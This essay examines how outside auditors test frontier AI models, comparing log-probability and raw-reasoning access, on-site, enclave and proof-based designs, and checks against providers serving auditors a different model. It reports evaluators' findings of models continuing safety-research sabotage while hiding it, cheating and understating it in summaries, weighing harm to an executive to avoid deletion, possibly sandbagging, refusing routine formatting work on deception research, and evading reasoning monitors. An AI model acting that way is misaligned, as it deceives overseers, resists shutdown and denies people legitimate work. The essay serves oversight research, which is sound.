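In the invented loan example, an auditor who sees the model's probabilities can identify every applicant whose result might have changed from "approve" to "refer" because of a small error in their recorded salary. With labels alone, the auditor would have to alter each application repeatedly until the answer changed.

Scores also let auditors check calibration, meaning whether events that a model rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Suppose the bank has a second model that estimates the risk of default, and it gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women a risk of 10% each. If 100 of the men and 50 of the women default, the model overstates the women's risk. If the bank approved all 2,000, an auditor who saw only the labels couldn't detect this. The auditor also needs the repayment records, which the model's API doesn't return.

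A single case, such as the misplaced 99.59% probability in OpenAI's guide to log-probabilities, is weak evidence that a model is overconfident. To test for overconfidence, an auditor would have to collect several hundred answers with probabilities near 99% and check whether about one in a hundred was wrong.

An auditor can test whether the bank's model uses a forbidden feature, such as the applicant's sex, by sending pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. Suppose the model lowers the logit for approval by 0.2 for women, which is enough to change the label for 2% of applicants. An auditor who sees only labels would have a 13% chance of finding no change in 100 pairs, while one who sees scores would find the shift in every pair. With 1,000 pairs, the labels would almost certainly reveal the shift too, though not its size, so the main benefit of the scores here is that the auditor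 needs fewer queries.

An explanation that lists a weight for sex might settle the question at once. A weight of zero would not rule out discrimination, however, because the model could rely on something correlated with sex, such as occupation. Casper and colleagues add that techniques for explaining a model by changing its inputs and watching its outputs are often misleading. They cite work showing that an adversary can exploit such techniques to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions. An auditor who receives logits as well as explanations can at least compare them. If the bank's explanation attributes 1.3 of an applicant's logit to the debt ratio, then resetting the ratio to a value that contributes nothing should lower the logit by 1.3.

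### What evaluators found by reading raw reasoning

The arithmetic above is sound, but there is much less published evidence of auditors using log-probabilities than raw reasoning. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to chains of thought so that they could identify sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or scheming that "might only be discernible through reading the chain-of-thought". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and also caught many cases of cheating.

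The strongest evidence comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises. AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol act as a research assistant and started it partway through tasks where sabotage of safety research had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but did not disclose this in the messages a user would see. The system card doesn't give the number of runs, so the 76% may rest on few cases.

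AISI also set machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores, to see what the model would do when it had a reason to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating in its final summary, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. In another set of tests, the model had to carry out an unwanted action secretly while completing a legitimate task. Monitors that read its reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that saw only its actions, especially when the reasoning was unsummarised. This matters for tiered access because the public receives at most a summary. OpenAI gives no figures for the difference.

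In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of three Claude models but not that of GPT-5. They also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and 26.5% when it did not. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. Each pair of figures compares two modes of the same model, so the difference does not measure exactly what someone reading only the answers would miss.

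The rate for GPT-5 was zero, which is close to uninformative. There may have been no suspicion of a test, or it may have appeared only in the model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues noted that they had less visibility into GPT-5, which also writes little text when it uses tools.

Reasoning can also show what a model considered and rejected. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in a fictional scenario where an executive is about to delete the model and is then trapped in a life-threatening situation. The model could cancel the call to the emergency services but never did, so its actions alone showed nothing wrong. In at least one run, though, the model considered in its reasoning whether leaving the executive incapacitated might stop the deletion, but decided against it.

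### When the reasoning did not settle the matter

METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Staff read 30, and an AI monitor screened the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it catches real sandbagging at the same rate, finding none in 51 runs is still consistent with the model sandbagging in up to about 7% of runs. METR drew no confident conclusion from so small a sample. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it could not verify, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

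Evaluators sometimes cannot tell whether a change in a model's reasoning is an improvement. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the newer model may have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness may have been less visible. A high rate is also a problem. According to a forum post, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research said it could not properly evaluate Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model was so aware of being tested.

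METR had access to raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and still could not say how capable the model was. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
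|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A model's reasoning can help show that it cheated, but not whether it would have solved the task honestly. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

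### What the written reasoning leaves out

An auditor who reads a model's chain of thought relies on it to reflect what drove the answer. METR tested this by giving models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. It reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. This supports relying on chains of thought to reveal complicated plans, which a model has to work out in writing. It gives less support for relying on them to reveal simple influences, such as a user's hint about the preferred answer, which can affect a model's answer without the model writing anything down.

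OpenAI found omissions of this simpler kind in its own models. When the user suggested an answer to a moral question, GPT-5.6 Sol often discussed the question without stating that the suggestion had influenced its conclusion, while GPT-5.5 frequently disclosed the influence. On medical questions, by contrast, GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's own diagnosis but presented its conclusion as if it had come from the clinical evidence alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often disclosed that the diagnosis had influenced it. Similarly, if a bank used a language model to process loans, an auditor could not conclude that an applicant's sex had played no part just because the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

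Chains of thought can also contain contradictory accounts. In one test, GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature, and it invented a backup refrigerator and a reading for it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes other cases in which the model made up similar justifications for covert actions while recognising elsewhere in its reasoning that they were deceptive. A summary that included the justification but left out the admission of deception would badly mislead an auditor.

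Auditors who can read a model's reasoning still need to read its final response. When GPT-5.6 Sol's tools failed, it sometimes planned to disclose the failure but then presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the chain of thought missed this deception because it appeared only in the final response.

Raw reasoning may not stay useful to auditors. OpenAI measures whether a model can control its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain keywords. With chains of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. AISI found no evidence that this yet invalidates monitoring. AISI also measured how much mathematics the model could do without visible reasoning. The limit was problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Both figures are low, but auditors will have less to read if models can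 do more without writing it down.

### Findings that need less than a richer tier, or more

Casper and colleagues' own paper includes evidence that auditors can do a lot with ordinary answers. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Prompts written or guided by people were also among the most effective attacks on language models. Anyone with a public account could have used either method.

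Ordinary outputs were also informative in the later assessments. An AI monitor screened 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for METR and flagged 27 as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14 of them. METR examined visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts, so for most of the 385 runs the monitor could judge only what the model did and said. Counting the cheats as failures cut the model's estimated time horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. When Souly and colleagues at AISI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their own work, it refused to format some text for their study, objecting that the work dealt with deception and tested for harmful abilities.

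In other cases, auditors needed a different model more than they needed detailed answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological content filters switched off, along with a version that OpenAI calls "railfree". This kind of access addresses Casper and colleagues' complaint about filters without requiring probabilities or reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments based on public information and products as "valuable but insufficient", partly because outsiders rarely learn the precise conditions under which a company ran its own evaluations. More detailed outputs would not reveal those conditions either.

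Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for findings that depend on a model's internals. Attacks computed from gradients often produce prompts that look like gibberish, and an auditor working from ordinary language would be very unlikely to find them by chance. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed, so an auditor who cannot fine-tune may wrongly conclude that they are gone. Internal activity can also help auditors rule out a behavior. If no classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be strong evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. A classifier that succeeded would not prove that the model does tailor them, because a model may encode a user's politics without this affecting its answers.

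Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and hard to scale, but developers still find internal values useful enough to rely on. OpenAI now runs classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol's internal activity as the model writes, and pauses the reply if the pattern suggests harmful content.

Raw reasoning complicates the paper's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues class access to it as black-box, and by that definition some of the most important audit findings of 2025 and 2026 came from black-box audits. The auditors needed text that the model had already written and that the company withheld from the public.

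METR identified a limit of that text in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's misconduct somewhat reassured METR because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to evade detection instead of to behave. METR concluded that evaluators cannot tell these two cases apart in a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

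## How the richer outputs are delivered

A company that agrees to show an auditor log-probabilities or raw reasoning must also decide how the auditor can use them. It can send them over the internet to the auditor's own computer, or keep them on a company laptop in a company office. It can also release only the final score, either by running the auditor's test on sealed hardware or by running the test itself and proving that it did so correctly. Keeping more data inside the company reduces what an auditor can lose or pass on, but each restriction also rules out some kinds of audit.

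### Extra fields sent to the auditor's computer

The simplest design is the public API with more fields in the reply. The auditor's program sends a query, a credential and a list of the extra outputs it needs. The server checks which of these the credential allows, runs the model, and returns the answer with the allowed extras, such as the log-probability of each token and the full reasoning. The weights stay on the company's servers, which is why the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues counts such interfaces among the safeguards for deeper access.

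The outputs are saved on the auditor's disk, where anyone who can open the file can copy it. Having the file lets the auditor analyse the replies with any software, return to them months later when a new question comes up, and ask a colleague to check the work. Remote testing is also quick to arrange. METR (2026) used an API for its preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks.

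How much a saved file gives away depends on which fields the server returns. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The text takes up about 20 kilobytes, and one log-probability per token adds about as much again. The full logits, at two bytes each, come to

5,000 × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 1 gigabyte

A reply of 5,000 tokens would contain 5,000 lists of logits, one for each token. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can find a model's width by collecting slightly more lists than the width itself. For a width of 4,096, that one reply could be enough, although lists from one text may vary less than lists from separate prompts. A limit on the number of queries would therefore do little to hide the width from an auditor who receives full logits.

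A narrower interface can avoid most of this. If an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular ten-token answer, the server can add up the ten log-probabilities and return only the total, instead of 100,000 logits for each token. In the earlier example of ten tokens with a probability of 40% each, the total is −9.16. But the auditor has to know in advance which answer to score.

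An interface costs little to run because the company already has a public one. Its weak point is the auditor's own security, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They point out that remote access exposes credentials over the internet and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. They consider the risk especially significant for interfaces that return logits or other internal values.

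Once auditors have the outputs, the company relies mostly on contracts to protect them. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which define the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to protect them. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpts do not specify whether testers must delete saved outputs or keep them on particular machines. OpenAI also offered "zero-data retention where needed", meaning the provider doesn't store a customer's queries and replies. This protects the auditor's test questions from the company but doesn't restrict the auditor's own copy of the answers.

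### Work on the company's premises and devices

In the second design, the auditor visits the company's office and logs in to a company-managed device. The auditor submits queries and test programs through that device, and the outputs stay on it. The auditor takes away notes and eventually a report, which the company may screen first.

Other industries have long given outsiders controlled on-site access to confidential material. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect the other side's source code on secured computers, under rules that forbid them to remove copies and require a log of every inspection. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. Visitors to some secure US government facilities hand over their phones. Charnock and colleagues draw on these precedents in their September paper and argue that deeper access can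 be safer on site than remotely.

Such controls are much better at stopping bulk copying than at keeping small secrets. An auditor could not carry the 16 million exchanges of a distillation campaign out of the building in a notebook, but could easily remember that a model's width is 4,096. Auditors on site may also learn things the company did not mean to share, since they could overhear a conversation or an employee might tell them more than they would put in writing. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site assessments may therefore pose greater risks to a company's intellectual property than remote ones.

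The design takes a lot of staff time. The company has to vet the auditors, prepare devices and supervised rooms, and escort people to sensitive systems, though much of this is similar to taking on a new employee. The burden is probably greater for auditors, because few organisations are qualified to do the work and each has to take people off other projects. As a rough indication of scale, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That sum covers far more than access to outputs.

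Auditors who work on site do not always get richer outputs. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could not put new questions to the model involved, which an auditor with an ordinary API key could have done. They worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, asked for a more complete set, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

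### A secure enclave that releases only agreed results

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the person running the machine. An audit in one would go roughly as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a test program and on what it may release.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software it is running. Both sides check it.
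3. The company sends in the model's weights, and the auditor sends in the test questions. Both encrypt their data so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and computes the result.
5. The enclave releases the result and erases everything else.

The test program can use any level of detail, including full logits and gradients, without showing them to the auditor. In the earlier example of a 400-question test, it could average the model's exact probabilities of answering correctly and release "70%, standard error 1.0". The company doesn't see the questions either, so it can't prepare the model for them. Neither an interface nor a company laptop offers this protection.

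A short result limits how much an auditor can copy. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about ten bits, however many logits the test program examined. Copying a billion weights exactly, at 16 bits each, would take at least 1.6 billion such scores. But if the program could release a score with ten decimal places, a dishonest auditor could hide part of a logit in the last digits. The company therefore has to read the program closely and limit the length and number of its results.

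OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask et al., 2024) describes the pilot, which used a small public language model in place of Claude. It therefore tested the procedure but not its performance on a commercial model. Charnock and colleagues cite the same work for a practical drawback: all parties still have to be online at the same time.

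The protection seems to add little computing time. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) compared language models running on the same chips with and without it. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the graphics chip. Most of the extra effort is therefore likely to go into agreeing on the program and checking it.

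An enclave's security also depends on its hardware. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker can forge an attestation. A company that hosts the machine could therefore read the auditor's test questions or run different software, while an auditor that hosts it could steal the company's weights.

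### A proof that reveals only the result

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without showing its inputs. Here the company runs the test itself and proves that it did so honestly, without giving the auditor's software access to the model.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't change them later without being caught. The auditor then sends the test inputs and a formula for the result. The company runs the model, computes the result and produces a proof that the result came from the committed weights. The auditor checks the proof with a short program.

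In the bank example, an auditor could send 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and ask how many pairs get different labels from the model. The bank would reply with a number, such as 20, and a proof that it is correct for the committed model. The auditor wouldn't learn which pairs those were or see any probabilities. Unlike an enclave, this design normally reveals the test inputs to the company, because the company has to run them. The proof also doesn't show that the bank uses the committed model for its real customers.

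The calculation is manageable for a small model such as the bank's, but it is still slow for language models. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The same run without a proof takes seconds at most. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 test questions would take one machine more than ten days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger would need about 25 hours per question. Charnock and colleagues conclude that privacy tools of this kind probably have to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

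The proof guarantees only that the company's arithmetic is correct. It doesn't make up for poorly chosen test questions, and the auditor can't look at the model's replies to find out what went wrong.

### Three levels of access

These designs leave open which outputs an auditor may use. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, with each level adding to the one before. They based the levels partly on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Besides outputs, the levels cover documents, fine-tuning and time, but the table includes only the outputs.

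| Level | Outputs it adds | When it might suit | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, including those of versions without safety training; raw chain of thought | Minor updates and low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities; the responses of safety filters | Significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full logits, gradients and internal activity | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results | "More innovative" |

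Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning in the lowest level. The code already requires signatories to provide chains of thought for monitoring after release, so they argue that providing them before release should pose similar risks. Practice seems to support this argument, since every company that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

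The boundary between AL2 and AL3 is less clear. Log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary contain almost everything that logits do. In practice, the two levels differ in how many tokens the server returns log-probabilities for, and the paper sets no number for AL2. AL2 also lets auditors change how the model samples tokens. Carlini and colleagues suspected that unlimited control over sampling might leak logits, so an AL2 auditor with enough queries might be able to work out some AL3 outputs.

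Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. However, their precedent for providing log-probabilities is an OpenAI document from 2023, and most commercial APIs have since reduced access to them. The researchers also acknowledge that they relied on public information, which may not match what companies give evaluators in private.

Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because evaluators then need fewer samples. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

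### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to

METR had already done short assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, and METR's six-day assessment at OpenAI followed that summer. In the autumn, both companies agreed to host outside evaluators for longer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its protocols include a section on "a secure, on-site environment".

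The clearest public terms are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. They will be able to read raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They aim to find out how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI will supply the devices and infrastructure on site, and Transluce may use "some of" its own tools and tests.

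Transluce doesn't mention logits or log-probabilities when describing these terms, so it is unclear whether its staff will receive them. It also doesn't say whether they may keep copies of the raw reasoning after the six weeks, though the use of OpenAI's devices suggests that most of it will stay on those devices. Transluce can request further access, which OpenAI may refuse. It intends to publish what it asked for and what it got, so readers may later learn whether it asked for log-probabilities.

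A team of six from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. They would probably need to read some raw chains of thought to answer the second question.

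OpenAI's outline of the first stage, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints (versions saved during training), evaluation results, records of flagged behaviour, and the tools and computing power for independent tests. It doesn't name raw reasoning or log-probabilities, although access to the models could include either. The outline has no rule on where Apollo Research may store the outputs.

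METR's planned work at OpenAI concentrates on one large training run. The plan would let METR sample from the relevant checkpoints and read transcripts from the run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will go beyond outputs and use its own platform to analyse model internals. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such white-box access on a closed model. However, Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

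On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the equipment includes laptops and that METR has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to continuing embedded evaluation.

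If Anthropic's risk teams can see logits, METR's staff presumably can too, but neither news account mentions logits, log-probabilities or raw reasoning. The accounts also don't explain whether METR may move outputs from the laptops to its own systems. Anthropic can reportedly require METR to redact information about the architectures of Anthropic's models, which would presumably include a model's width if METR had worked it out from logits.

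| Arrangement | Length | Outputs described | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Raw reasoning from a handful of models; saved transcripts | OpenAI devices on site; some of Transluce's own tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints; evaluation results; flagged behaviour | Tools and computing power that OpenAI provides |
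| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Whatever the internal tools show; no list of outputs | Anthropic laptops and office space |

The raw reasoning in Transluce's agreement falls under AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, and the published descriptions do not show that any of these three teams will receive the additional outputs of AL2. The companies have relaxed their rules on internal records and conversations with staff more visibly than their rules on numerical outputs. Even so, Transluce stresses that its access is not "employee-like", and Mowshowitz argues that the OpenAI pilots fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that nobody had yet set a standard for what information embedded evaluators should receive.

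### What an auditor can still do under each design

The designs differ most when an audit doesn't go as planned. The table compares them on four tasks, assuming the auditor is allowed to use log-probabilities and raw reasoning in each.

| Task | Special interface | On-site work | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average a model's probabilities on a fixed test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
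| Search step by step for a wording that makes a harmful reply likelier | Yes | Yes, with permitted tools | Only with a search program agreed in advance | Impractical for a large model |
| Read the reasoning and follow up surprises | Yes | Yes | Only if the agreed results include transcripts | No |
| Let another team reanalyse the outputs | If the contract allows | Only if the company admits them | No, though they could repeat the test | No, though anyone can check the proof |

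Enclaves and proofs suit fixed tests with numerical results, where the auditor knows the question beforehand. They work poorly for the most informative audits of 2025 and 2026, in which people read a model's reasoning and found things they had not expected. An AI monitor could read the reasoning inside an enclave and release only a count of suspicious cases, but the auditor could not tell from the count whether those cases were false alarms. When METR's monitor flagged seven transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible sandbagging, all seven were false alarms.

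Auditors working on site can still read the richer outputs, but they are limited in which tools they can use. An evaluation organisation may have spent years building its software on its own computers and with other companies' models, and the host has to approve whatever it brings in. Transluce has permission to use only some of its tools. These limits matter less for reading transcripts than for running searches that need thousands of automated queries, or for comparing a model's log-probabilities with those of a competitor's model under identical conditions.

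Replication is difficult in every design except an interface that several organisations can use. Charnock and colleagues argue in their January paper that independent replication requires stable access to the same model, even after the company replaces it. An outside team can't rerun Transluce's tests on an internal-only model, and OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing any results about such models. Outsiders face a similar problem with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

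## Whether auditors and the public are served the same model

When an auditor uses a special login, the company can tell which queries belong to an audit. It could route those queries to a better-behaved model than the one its customers use, and the auditor's findings would then describe a model that nobody else gets. Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this on their own, because the company chooses which weights to use with them.

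### Two changed answers in 400

Suppose a regulator sends a bank's loan model 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The model approves 120 men (60%) and 108 women (54%), a gap of 6 points, so the bank should fail. If the bank changes two of the women's refusals to approvals before it replies, the women's rate rises to 55% and the bank passes, but its customers still get the old decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, to pass, a bank must change at least as many answers as the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit times the size of the smaller group, which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2.

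More detailed outputs might not expose the trick, because the bank could run a complete substitute model with its own consistent probabilities and explanations. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proved that an auditor who sees only the answers from the audit interface can't detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold.

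Something similar has happened outside AI audits. Godinot and colleagues' 2023 paper, since revised, cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The paper also cites researchers who found large discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, though such discrepancies don't show intent.

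### Differences with innocent causes

A company might quantise the public model to save money and leave the auditors' copy alone, without meaning to mislead anyone. Quantisation means running a model with lower-precision numbers, for instance 8 bits per weight instead of 16, which slightly changes its answers. Updates can reach one tier before the other, and the public product may have filters that the company has switched off for auditors, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. Mistakes can also make the two models' answers differ. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

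A measured difference between the auditor and public tiers is therefore weak evidence of deceit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of access to leading models, reports evidence of substitution only when a service's answers match a specific other model. Auditors could apply the same standard before accusing anyone. They should still investigate innocent differences, since a safety finding about the full-precision model may not hold for a quantised one. For a fair comparison, they also need at least one setting in the auditor tier that matches the public product exactly, including its filters.

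### Comparing the text from each tier

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to two services and collects several answers to each. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt x, both services give each possible answer y with the same probability:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

To compare two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. The statistic, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

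(average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q)

For example, suppose a prompt has a yes-or-no answer. The public tier answers "yes" 50% of the time and the auditor tier 90% of the time. Two public answers match with probability 0.5, two auditor answers match with probability 0.82, and a public answer matches an auditor answer with probability 0.5. The statistic is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the tiers were identical, it would average zero but vary a little by chance from sample to sample. The auditor can estimate this variation by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

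In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each service, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a change such as quantisation or watermarking about three times in four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1.

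An auditor could use the same test on two tiers without the weights of either. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts it to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose instead of what they write.

### How the checks fared against a cheating provider

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this test and several others in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, assuming that the provider substitutes a cheaper model and tries to hide the substitution.

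| Check | What it can detect | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each model's writing style | Different models, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | Quantised versions: accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | Its family and developer | Its size and precision; a hidden instruction could also make it claim another identity |
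| Equality test on text | Quantised 70-billion-parameter models, if they answer most queries | Quantised smaller models; a substitute that answers only 20% of queries |
| Benchmark scores | Much weaker models | Quantised models: one scored 77.8% against the original's 78.2% |
| Exact match of the most likely text | Nothing reliably | Commercial services never exactly matched a local copy in 100 queries |
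| Log-probabilities | Quantisation and small version changes | Honest servers also differ slightly, and the auditor needs a trusted copy for comparison |
| Secure hardware | Changes to the weights or software it attests | Works only if the provider installs it |

The equality test did worse here than in the original study. On three quantised models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, its power stayed below 20% and was often near the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Gao and colleagues' median covered a different mix of changes, including watermarks, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor should try the test on variants known to differ before treating a pass as reassuring.

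Cai and colleagues judged log-probabilities the strongest of the software checks, but warned that a provider could evade this check by returning the correct ones only for queries it recognised as part of an audit. A provider with a separate auditor tier would already know which queries came from auditors.

### Comparing log-probabilities

When the auditor and public services both return log-probabilities, comparing them is very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send each service the single letter "x" ten times, requesting one token and recording the log-probabilities of the top few candidates. They average the results for each token and take the mean absolute difference between the two services' averages. Randomly shuffling the responses between the services and recalculating this difference shows how large a difference chance could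 produce.

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the equality test on text. Over four months the team monitored 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) and found 37 suspected changes. But the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the two providers that answered the team's questions declined to give details.

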